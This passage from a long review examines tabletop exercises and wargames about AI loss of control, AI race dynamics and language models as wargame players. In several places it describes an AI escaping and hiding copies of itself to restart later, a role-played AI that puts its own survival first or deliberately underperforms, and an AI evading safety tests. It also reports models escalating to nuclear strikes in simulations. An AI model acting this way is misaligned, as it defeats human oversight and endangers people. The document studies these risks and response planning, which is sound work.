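The exercise also can't show that the capabilities would work, because the players never had them. To address this, RAND planned to give players in later runs a tool for rapid attribution, or a version of the scenario in which critical infrastructure is better protected. It also planned to ask players to criticise ready-made playbooks. Comparing such groups with the first four would begin to show which capabilities change people's decisions. It would be weaker evidence of whether a capability would work in a real crisis,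 because the scenario's author decides how accurate an attribution tool is in the exercise.

The scenario may also be too difficult to be a useful test of a response plan. Many players thought that if a rogue agent was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. If no plan could succeed, even a good one would fail, and the organisers would learn little about its quality. To test a plan, they need a scenario that players could handle well, which probably means starting earlier.

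The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that did start earlier. The institute, a US think tank, ran it in Washington in April 2025. The exercise opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and then signs that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual tasks). Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. Having participants play China is an advantage over Robot Insurgency, in which the American players could only guess how China would react.

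One attendee said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that would cover every such crisis. He may be right, but a government doesn't need one plan for everything. It could write a plan for one kind of incident and test it.

### Is there a plan to test?

In RAND's July 2025 emergency-response proposals, Somani and colleagues divide the problem into detecting a loss of control, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that governments consider making developers report incidents, and that developers prepare containment measures they can deploy quickly. They also recommend that developers write escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises to make sure the protocols work.

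These are specifications for a plan, and important parts are still missing. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among the companies' safety frameworks. If nobody has decided when a company should raise the alarm, an evaluator can't say whether it did so too late.

A company could set its own threshold for loss of control and start the exercise there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, among them scheming, manipulation and deception, and each could become an inject, an event introduced during the exercise. For example, an exercise controller could add a false log entry to the monitoring system showing that a model had hidden part of its work from its operators. The evaluator would then time how long the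 report took to reach someone with the authority to stop the model. The company could repeat the exercise every few months with a different sign, without needing a global catastrophe scenario.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, concentrates more on what to do beforehand. Its paper *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works, placed 12 concrete scenarios on a graph by how severe the harm was and how hard it was to stop, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. An exercise about response is most useful for the bounded kind, because a deviation is unlikely to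 need a cabinet-level response and no response could reverse strict loss of control.

Under their playbook, decision-makers should examine where and why they deploy an AI system, which resources they give it access to, and which actions they authorise it to take. In the invented hospital incident, the bed-management agent needed the bed lists, but it could rent servers only because the hospitals had also given it a payment account. Planners could find that mistake by checking each item the agent could access before anyone switched it on. A tabletop exercise might help persuade a hospital manager to remove the account.

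Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will be enough in the long run. As AI systems become more capable, companies and governments will have strong reasons to give them more access in more sensitive places. They argue that some system will eventually be able to cause a loss of control if anything goes wrong with it. The cause could be misalignment, where the system pursues goals people didn't intend, or a simple malfunction. In one harmless malfunction, the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could respond to a question about a rare string of letters by explaining the word "distribute". Since nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction, they conclude that society should prepare as though control will eventually fail.

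This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a risk that nobody can rule out may still be very small, and Stix and colleagues deliberately don't estimate its size. But failure doesn't have to be inevitable to justify a response plan, just as offices have fire plans although most of them never burn down. The larger problem for anyone designing an exercise is that Stix and colleagues recommend "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" without working out what the plans would contain.

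### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes furthest in describing what responders would do. The framework uses the definition of loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, under which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the systems, removing the threat and recovering. If it is impossible, a response plan is no use, and only work done in advance to keep control recoverable can help.

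Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases in two. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against human control, so responders escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the system is no longer a threat. In an accidental case, control fails for some other reason, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Here the framework relies on circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. The measures also depend on how serious the incident is:

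| Severity | If the AI system is working against people | If control failed by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0, which needs no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve the next step |
| Class 1, which justifies significant restrictions | Cutting network connections and access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and divided national networks |
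| Class 2, which justifies widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

Responders should move up a class only when the incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage the stronger measures would cause. This rule stops them from blacking out a country over a minor fault, but they could act dangerously late if they count only the damage that has already happened. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Action would be most effective during that window, when the damage may still be close to zero. Responders would therefore have to act on a forecast of the damage, and an exercise could show whether they are willing to.

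Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out the problem that worried RAND's players most. It excludes detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it doesn't explain how responders would tell an accidental loss of control from an adversarial one. If they treat an adversarial system as an accident, they may reset the circuit breakers and let it out again. An exercise could give engineers the framework and ambiguous logs, ask them to choose a response, and then tell them whether it was correct. If most groups chose wrongly, responders would need either a better way to tell the two apart or a first step that is safe in both cases.

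The response also has to continue after containment. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI system that hides copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts the system once people relax their restrictions. Robot Insurgency ends long before this point. A third turn, set a month later, could put ministers under pressure to reconnect the networks while the engineers still can't promise that they have found every copy.

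Preparing for a loss of control that can't be reversed requires a different sort of exercise. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renews their authorisation, with hardware enforcing this so that software can't override it. Gruetzemacher also suggests that power stations should keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that nobody can bypass by hacking. Some of RAND's players similarly asked for physical switches. Talking about such a switch reveals little about whether it works, so operators would need an operations-based exercise in which somebody goes to the site and uses it.

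The smallest incidents are generally the easiest to rehearse properly. A company can trigger a kill switch on a test cluster, time the shutdown and check whether any copies of the system survived. A government won't turn off the national grid for practice, so for a Class 2 incident it can rehearse only the decision and perhaps a few local shutdowns. The early stages may also be the most important. Gruetzemacher argues that, without major regulation, only developers are likely to stop an adversarial incident before it outgrows Class 0. On that view, most practice should take place inside AI companies, with the engineers who could stop an escape, and cabinet exercises should prepare governments to respond if those engineers fail.

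Companies may not prepare enough for joint responses on their own. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that their policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. A company that pays for shared preparations gets only part of the benefit, because everyone else gains too, including its competitors. Mengesha suggests that companies and governments borrow from nuclear safety and pandemic planning by making commitments in advance, agreeing on shared protocols and setting up permanent forums for coordination. Once those protocols are written, a joint exercise could test them.

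### Does the law require any of this?

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, comes closest to requiring a plan for loss of control. It is the first US state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its findings name loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to Stix and colleagues, loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report.

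The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the law as requiring published safety frameworks and transparency reports, setting up incident reporting and protecting whistleblowers. That list doesn't include exercises, so a company could publish a response procedure that its staff had never tried.

The reporting rules would still make good material for an exercise. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and in some cases within 24 hours, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread around the world in a week, so a report on day 15 would have come too late. Players could practise deciding which deadline applies and whether the incident counts at all. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislation's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.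 An agent that has escaped but hasn't yet hurt anyone would be harder to classify, though an early warning would help most at that stage.

The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says that every three months, developers must also send the office an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The office could use these assessments to write realistic scenarios. A joint exercise with a developer would show whether a report submitted at night reaches someone who understands it.

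According to Stix and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk that covered companies must assess and mitigate. Mitigation could include exercises, but technical safeguards alone could also count. China has gone further in specifying how to respond. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee released a draft emergency response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The document is guidance for companies rather than a statute.

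General emergency laws could also apply. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers preparation, response and recovery for a wide range of emergencies, and its duties fall on bodies such as the emergency services, councils and utilities. The UK government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* invited opinions on whether the law needs to change. The Act isn't specific to AI. It could help a city cope with a power cut caused by an AI system, but it doesn't require the system's developer to practise stopping the system.

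CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the US government's AI Action Plan left gaps in coverage and open questions about who has the authority to do what. RAND's players would have needed answers to such questions before ordering a shutdown. Stix and colleagues describe a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Curi reports that another bill, which would require a kill switch on advanced AI, has support from both parties and some of the industry. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, but if the kill-switch bill passes, regulators could at least require each developer to show, in a drill, which of its own systems the switch stops and how long that takes.

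## How do games about the race to advanced AI work?

Games about the race to advanced AI start years before any disaster, when nobody has yet built a dangerous system. The players decide how fast to build one and how to deal with their rivals, so if disaster comes, their earlier decisions have usually helped to cause it. Robot Insurgency, by contrast, opens after a cyberattack has killed people.

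Organisers and players have described two such games in some detail. One, Intelligence Rising, grew out of a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. The other belongs to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Both games are wargames because they have opposing players, though the organisers call them tabletop exercises.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

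The game began as a free role-play with hardly any rules, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game was developed. Each turn covered two years. Players did whatever they liked, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. Play usually went on until somebody built "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

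The designers later added structure. There are now four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget, scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power, and "talent", which covers researchers, data and computing power. In each turn, a team divides its talent among research projects and picks two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. If a government uses both actions to try to win an election, it has none left for AI that turn.

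The projects come from a technology tree, a chart of which advances have to come before others. Some advances create "concerns", such as mass unemployment, which lower a score for global stability until somebody deals with them. Teams can keep their actions or their research secret. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it assigns to a project.

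### One turn

Suppose that in an invented game, players roll one die for each unit of talent assigned to a project, and the project succeeds if at least one die shows a five or a six. Alphabet has four units of talent. If it puts all four into the next level of AI capability, its chance of success is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. If it moves two of them to a safety project, each project has a chance of 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. The players can therefore see how much working on safety lowers their chance of reaching the next capability level.

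The teams negotiate before they act. The US president asks Alphabet to work on safety, and Alphabet agrees in return for lighter regulation. The China and Tencent players plan their turn together. Every team then commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices. Alphabet breaks its promise and secretly puts all four units into capability. The United States offers visas to foreign researchers and spends its other action on the coming election. China publicly proposes a safety treaty and secretly uses its cyber power to steal Alphabet's research.

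The facilitator now resolves all of this at once. Alphabet rolls a one, two, three and five, so it reaches the next level. The theft also needs a roll, which the facilitator makes easier because nobody has defended Alphabet's network. The theft succeeds, and only the China players hear about it. The facilitator decides that the visas will bring one more unit of talent next turn. In the public update, two years have passed, Alphabet's new product has put call-centre workers out of work, and global stability has fallen from six to five.

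The US players now wrongly believe that American safety research is going well and that China is a level behind, and they will rely on both beliefs in the next round of talks. Much of what has happened also depended on the facilitator, who could as easily have ruled that Congress blocked the visas and nobody came.

### Forty-three games

Facilitators ran 43 games with the online version of these rules between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports the lessons three facilitators drew from these games. The facilitators had filled in a form after only 17 of them. For the study, each reread the forms from their own games and separately listed the lessons they remembered. A fourth researcher, who had run none of the games, then led a session in which the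 three sorted their lessons into groups.

They found 12 clusters of recurring behaviour, and the table gives six patterns from them. The middle column shows what the game's design contributed to each pattern, because a pattern produced by the rules is poor evidence about the real world.

| What facilitators saw | What the design contributed | What players added |
|---|---|---|
| Companies nearly always raced when research was public | Rapid progress, and victory for a team that gets far enough ahead | They poached each other's staff and put off safety work until late in the game |
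| Spying and hacking were common | Secret actions, and a cyber-power score that can win the game | They broke in secret the promises they made in public |
| Governments reacted too late | Companies pull ahead by default unless governments act early | Some worked on misinformation while companies were close to radically transformative AI |
| In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader | One team's victory can shut out the others | They judged an attack safer than letting a rival win |
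| Treaties to slow down broke | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply | At least one usually cheated |
| No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over an imminent danger | Facilitators offered a delay in almost every game | Every team went ahead |

Sudden crises tended to come in the last turns. Often one bloc led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so the second could steal the first's work just before the end and change who was winning. In about a third of the more recent games, China took Taiwan's advanced chip factories by force. Such disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the players trust each other less. Global stability typically fell from seven out of ten at the start to two or three by the fourth turn.

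The players' refusal to delay is the hardest pattern to blame on the rules, because facilitators put the choice to them directly. Many of the players also knew a lot about AI safety and, as company bosses, had spent the game lecturing governments about it. But they chose at the end of a long session, with no later turn in which to suffer the consequences, and a player who waits may never find out how the story ends. Real executives would have to live in the world afterwards, which could make them more careful.

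The games that ended well usually involved early cooperation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that pausing before anyone reached the most advanced systems often prevented catastrophe, though they think such caution may be less realistic. These results should worry a government that hopes to rely on companies to hold back at the last moment, even if the exact frequencies mean little.

Players' accounts of one online game show how an agreement can collapse. The United States and China had spent six years of game time negotiating a pact to stop most research on AI capabilities. Then China came close to winning on cyber power. The US players told Alphabet that they would ignore a forbidden project on cyber weapons, but Alphabet took advantage of this to pursue human-level AI instead. The United States had no actions left that turn, one of its players had about two minutes to think of a response,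 and China attacked Alphabet's headquarters.

But the Alphabet player had meant to do the research in secret, and did it openly partly because the rules for secret actions weren't clear. This confusion about the rules helped start a war. The end of that game also complicates the claim about delay. Once China had a decisive lead, it spent years checking that its system was safe before fully deploying it. This is only one case, but it suggests that players may be willing to wait when nobody can overtake them.

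The study reports its own limitations. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions, and wrote the study. They also shared lessons as they went along, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent observations. Players came mostly through word of mouth, and in at least 25 games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The companies in the game were large, established firms, although start-ups such as OpenAI led much of the real progress.

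These limits affect two findings in particular. In the games, China usually took safety at least as seriously as the United States did, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually upset existing agreements. Most of the players were from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. Both patterns may therefore reflect how one social circle imagines these governments more than how the governments would behave.

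### Playing the AI

Teams build AI in Intelligence Rising, but in the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person also plays the AI. The exercise starts from AI 2027, the group's April 2025 scenario in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in a game with 11 other people. Goldman (2025), in *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out*, reports that it lasted five hours, in 30-minute rounds that each represented a few months. Other players represented the US president and chief of staff, the branches of the US government, China's government and its AI companies, Taiwan and NATO. The roles also included the leading Western AI company, its competitors, the companies' safety teams, outside safety researchers, and the press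 and public. A facilitator ran the game and sometimes rolled dice when an outcome was uncertain.

A dice roll also determined the AI's goals. In Adler's account, the roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick. A different roll could produce an AI that shares human values, and the other players wouldn't know which kind they were dealing with. In another game, the American AI was on the humans' side but kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified the Western players, who assumed it was plotting against them. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

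Hiding the AI's goals is a good design choice because developers can't reliably tell what goals a real system has either. The other players have to judge the AI by its behaviour. But the designers choose which goals are possible and how likely each one is. If five of the six faces on a die gave the AI selfish goals, most games would feature a dangerous AI only because of how the designers set up the die.

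Adler also points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A human win against him is therefore weak evidence that people could contain such a system. The game can also overstate an AI's abilities. If the AI player says that the AI persuades a minister, somebody has to decide whether it works, and nobody has seen superhuman persuasion. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, one participant in an AI Futures game wished for accurate responses to players' creative strategies, instead of quick rulings from a game master short of time. The same person thought a different AI game, which took an hour and a half, had taught them about as much.

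Adler was most surprised that the main power struggle might be between AI systems rather than between AI and people. He concluded that people need to monitor the messages AI agents send each other and should limit what agents can do, as companies do to guard against disloyal employees. However, the organisers had added a second AI player, controlled by the Chinese government, which Adler hadn't expected and which made some struggle between the AIs likely. The case for monitoring agents' messages is still reasonable, but it depends on how real agents communicate. The game mainly prompted Adler to think about it.

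### One exercise, two endings

Another player took part in two versions of the AI Futures exercise. The humans easily won the first, in which the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The AIs easily won the second, called "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government was the unusually worried and competent one. It considered both a catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable, while the other players behaved as people would expect.

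The player's explanation is based on what each side gets if talks fail. The United States has more computing power, so without an agreement it will probably win the race, with some risk that AI takes over. If it offers China a pause and a share of the future, China gains by accepting. In the version where the United States made that offer, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China asks for a pause instead, a US government that isn't worried about an AI takeover has little reason to agree, because it expects to win anyway.

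Readers can check that reasoning without playing. The conclusion would change if China had as much computing power as the United States, or if the US government came to fear a takeover. Timing also mattered, because "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to see someone try again.

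The two games also differed in other ways. The players draw the AI's goals afresh each time, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous AI in the game they lost. In that game, the AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly looked for outrageous behaviour that this AI would have avoided. The player also doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. One game of each version is too few to show how much any of these differences mattered, though more games would help, within statistical limits.

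Even so, the comparison shows why a report that "the humans won" is nearly useless without the starting conditions. The version the humans won resembles the organisers' own proposal. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a "Plan A" in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up. *AI 2040* lists tabletop exercises among the things that informed it. The designers made the game's US government unusually wise, so its win doesn't show that a real government would follow the plan. The useful result is the reason the plan worked in the game, which critics can examine.

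### Do players only rediscover what the designers believe?

Critics of AI 2027 thought that its timeline was too fast and that it underestimated the limits from hardware, energy and regulation. When Goldman raised these criticisms, Adler replied that nobody can be sure what will happen, but that the world should be ready in case the forecast comes true. This is a good reason to rehearse the scenario, but the game doesn't test the forecast, because AI improved at the pace set in AI 2027 whatever the players did. Progress could not have stalled for lack of electricity, for example.

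There is also a risk of circular reasoning. *AI 2027*, Manuel's forum post introducing the scenario, quotes its authors as naming wargames among their sources. Games helped to shape the scenario, the scenario now sets the pace of new games, and the new games have informed the next scenario. Someone who came across these separately might mistake them for independent support. Intelligence Rising has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its designers made companies outrun governments that don't act early, and one of the study's main messages to policymakers is that governments are always catching up.

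In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a related complaint about the AI companies' rehearsals for the aftermath of a cyberattack. Lawson argues that in thirty years of debate on cybersecurity, news media have repeatedly treated frightening scenarios as evidence that the threat is real. Race games are especially open to this misuse because their stories are vivid. A journalist could easily report that AI "caused a nuclear war in a simulation", even though a facilitator and dice rolls had decided most of the steps.

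The designers reply that they want to learn how people's choices interact. Avin and colleagues hold that role-play suits problems in which outcomes depend on several parties' decisions, the parties are in conflict, and nobody can list all the options in advance. An expert can think carefully about what China and Alphabet each want, but will struggle to work out how they would react to each other over six rounds. On this view, designers can choose every assumption in a game and still be surprised by how it plays out.

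In "Optimal China", missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, and Taiwan suddenly became more important. For example, if Taiwan's factories add 5% to the world's stock of AI chips each month and strikes destroy four-fifths of that stock, the same monthly output equals 25% of what remains. An attack meant to slow the race could therefore make Taiwan more valuable to control. The arithmetic is simple once someone has thought of it, and anyone can check it or dispute the numbers without having to trust the game.

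Intelligence Rising's designers also changed their minds about some things, which suggests that the games did more than reflect their existing beliefs. They became much more worried that a country falling behind would start a war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy, because they had seen rivals in the games wreck careful safety work to avoid being dominated. The designers judged the outcomes of those attacks themselves, so the games don't show how likely such a war is. But the motive is plausible regardless of those outcomes, and negotiators could address it by working on guarantees for whoever comes second.

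The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly to jolt players and partly so that the political world would still look familiar by the end. They warned players in every debrief that the pace was exaggerated. They later found, to their "chagrin", that it was closer to what happened than their forecasts were. This doesn't show that the rest of the game was accurate, but it is a reason for game designers to include futures they consider unlikely.

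The objection is right about conclusions that the designers built in, such as the speed of progress or the chance that an AI is misaligned. It is much less damaging to reasoning that players discover and outsiders can then test. A careful report would separate the two by publishing the rules, the odds and the facilitator's main rulings alongside the story. For both games, readers have to piece much of this together from descriptions and players' accounts.

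Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked other teams to build and run their own games so that everyone could compare lessons. Sentient Futures, which works on animal welfare, ran the AI 2027 exercise once unchanged and then rewrote it. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes the new version, which has four rounds over three hours and roles for meat producers and alternative-protein companies. In November 2026 RAND published a report by Tobias Sytsma on 26 games about economic disruption from AI, in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. These games were designed around different questions, so they can't yet confirm or refute the patterns from Intelligence Rising.

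The most direct test would be to change one assumption at a time, for example by fixing the AI's goals and the game's starting date and varying only which government is worried. This would take many games, and it is hard to gather a dozen knowledgeable people for five hours even once. According to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project hopes to reach millions of players with an online version in which language models could play the other characters and no facilitator would be needed. That would make such comparisons easier to run, if the models play their parts believably.

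## Can AI models take the place of human players?

Exercises with human players are slow and expensive to repeat. The 43 online games of Intelligence Rising, for example, took almost four years. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same scenario hundreds of times.

Using AI models to help prepare, run and analyse an exercise, while people still make the decisions, is a much smaller step than letting the models play. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest using models to draft scenarios and injects, look for implausible details, and prepare answers to questions that players might ask. A model could also help the facilitator judge an unusual move, and afterwards search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. A few seminars at the US Army War College used models to speed up adjudication in the 2026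 academic year, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026).

### How Snow Globe works

Snow Globe, open-source software from IQT Labs, can do any of these jobs, including playing. IQT Labs is part of a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes the software's three kinds of agent. The control agent acts as the facilitator. Player agents stand in for participants, and each can have a written persona, such as a lawyer or a data scientist. A team agent collects several players' answers and has a leader combine them into one.

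In each round, the software sends a player its persona, the story so far and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The player replies in prose, so it isn't restricted to a list of moves. If the players are opponents, the control agent then receives all their plans, with an instruction to combine them into a single account of the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the model add outside events. In one game about a breakaway province, several of its leaders suddenly defected. A person can take over any role through a web page, so a human minister could face a simulated enemy or consult simulated advisers.

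Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that in this arrangement the model's text determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. Suppose a model plays a minister who shuts down a runaway agent by cancelling its passwords. If the same model also decides whether the shutdown worked, it may make the same mistake about passwords twice, and nobody will notice. Matlin argues that no wargame of this kind should inform crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument for its safety that outsiders can check.

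### An AI incident in under a minute

Hogan and Brennen tried Snow Globe on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which participants draw a random AI incident and then a series of random injects. A single AI player replaced the whole group and played the management of a technology company. In the incident it drew, the company's chess-playing robot had broken its seven-year-old opponent's finger at a tournament.

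The model proposed an apology, support for the child's medical treatment, and an investigation of the robot's design and the video footage. If the investigation found a fault, the company would recall the product. The model also proposed more safety training for staff, and regular updates for the family, the chess community and the public.

In the next inject, employees were furious because most had learned about the accident online or from people outside the company. The model responded with open forums for staff, press releases, training in communication and a role for employees in analysing incidents.

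A small group of people may need twenty minutes or more to play a full game, while AI models can play one in less than a minute on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, one computer could play a thousand games in under 17 hours.

Hogan and Brennen consider the first answer well-rounded, and it does cover most of the subjects a manager would expect. But it leaves out the most urgent decision, which is to take the company's other robots out of service during the investigation. The second answer doesn't address why nobody told the staff. Neither answer includes a responsible person or a deadline. A current model would probably do better than the small ones that ran on such hardware in 2024, but it still wouldn't have information about the company that nobody had written down. For example, real managers might realise during the exercise that their head of communications has no deputy, while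 a model could only make up that detail.

### AI advisers for human players

In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in December 2025, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues describe a game in which people made the decisions and Snow Globe supplied advice. In April 2025, six players worked on a geopolitical crisis with assistants that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The players chose from six personas, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician, and used the assistants to look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

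The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said that the assistants had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. Nobody played without an assistant for comparison, so the game doesn't show whether the advice led to better decisions. Everyone who responded thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, the most experienced with AI, had asked an assistant for its sources.

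An earlier trial with a smaller model, Mistral 7B, went less well. Some players treated it as a search engine and became frustrated when it couldn't tell them about current events. The team had customised an assistant for each player, but the assistants all behaved much alike. In testing, Mistral 7B also often recommended negotiation when that didn't fit its persona, while larger models kept to their personas better.

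### Do models play like people?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and AI models played the same game, a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts formed 48 teams and played two moves, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 games. The more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

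The discussions differed too. Simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. All three models date from before 2025, so these results are out of date. The design is still good, and researchers should repeat the study with current models.

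*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of MBA students, rather than experts, in four crisis simulations. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, depending on the model, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

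The second-round result may look bad only because the models lacked information. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in one answer. Solopova and colleagues also don't report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so readers can't tell whether 54% is low.

In the National Security Institute's Arctic wargame, 15 NATO attachés faced an older model, "ChatGPT 4.0", playing Russia. The model caused them real difficulties. For example, it invented a legal justification for Russia's presence in disputed waters, and the attachés had to debate how to answer this baseless but plausible claim. Specialists on Russia found the model's play coherent but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, and it once proposed a UN environmental conference that served no obvious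 Russian aim. This caution was partly due to the organisers' prompt, which penalised escalation.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decision-making wouldn't capture "how weird people are". That is a fair objection to using a model in place of a particular minister. But exercises often use human stand-ins too. A model playing China only has to do better than an American in the same role, who may not be good at predicting what Beijing would do either.

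### Why do AI players escalate?

AI players are best known for escalating. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, and all showed some form of escalation, including nuclear strikes in rare cases. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, she added that nobody really knew why.

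Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found something similar with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 nuclear crises against one another, without human players. No model chose to give in or withdraw. Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a time limit.

Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies.

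In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a September article in War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the game itself may cause AI players to escalate. They had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The countries avoided war in the first version, and again in a second that gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third, League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

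Other games seem to fit this explanation:

| Game | How the AI players moved | What the instructions asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Chose from a list of 30 actions | Goals set by the game | Tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Wrote their own moves | Nothing, so players set their own goals | No war |
| League and Dawson, third version | Wrote their own moves | One side must settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear strikes |
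| Hogan and Brennen, two "doves" | Wrote their own moves | Avoid war at all costs | Armed conflict in 1 of 20 games |
| Hogan and Brennen, two "hawks" | Wrote their own moves | Pursue national aims even if it means war | Armed conflict in 14 of 20 games |
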